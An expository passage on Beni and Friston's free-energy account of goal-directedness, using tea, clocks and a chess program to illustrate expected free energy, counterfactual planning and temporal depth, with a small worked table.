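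A cup of tea cooling to room temperature can be described as reducing free energy. Beni and Friston allow it a rudimentary kind of goal-directedness, but the cup doesn't need a model of what would happen if it acted differently. They say much the same of evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without foresight. A person who adds cold milk to hot tea does anticipate the result, so on this view people can have goals, unlike the weather.

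Such planners use expected free energy, which is the expected cost of an action minus the information it is likely to provide. Suppose a person thinks the tea is equally likely to be too hot or fine, and that tasting it would show which. Tasting it then provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. If the expected cost is 2 for a gulp and 0.2 for a small sip, the expected free energy is about 1.31 for the gulp and −0.49 for the sip.

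| Action | Expected cost | Expected information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulp | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Small sip | 0.2 | 0.69 | −0.49 |
| Leave the tea alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person compares alternatives and takes a small sip. An escapement pushes the pendulum when it reaches the release angle, without any such comparison.

Predicting far into the future is not enough, however. An astronomical clock can show eclipses that are years away, much further ahead than most animals plan, but it makes a single prediction and does not act on it. Beni and Friston therefore need their condition that the model cover counterfactual outcomes, or what would happen under different actions. A clock does not model these, even if its forecasts are accurate.

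Baltieri and colleagues' objection still applies, since an observer could attribute a deep model to a shallow system. Beni and Friston say that planners *look as if* they evaluate their choices, and they warn against taking every feature of a Markov blanket model literally. Behaviour can provide some evidence of planning, but only in situations that no simple rule covers. Suppose a clock with a rewinding motor receives a warning that the power will be off tomorrow, and it rewinds its weight tonight. A motor that responds only to a low weight wouldn't do this, but one that also follows the rule "rewind whenever a warning arrives" would, without comparing any outcomes.

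Temporal depth also gives a very different ranking from self-maintenance. A chess program that compares many possible moves and replies would rank above a bacterium, although the bacterium rebuilds itself and the program does nothing to keep its computer running.
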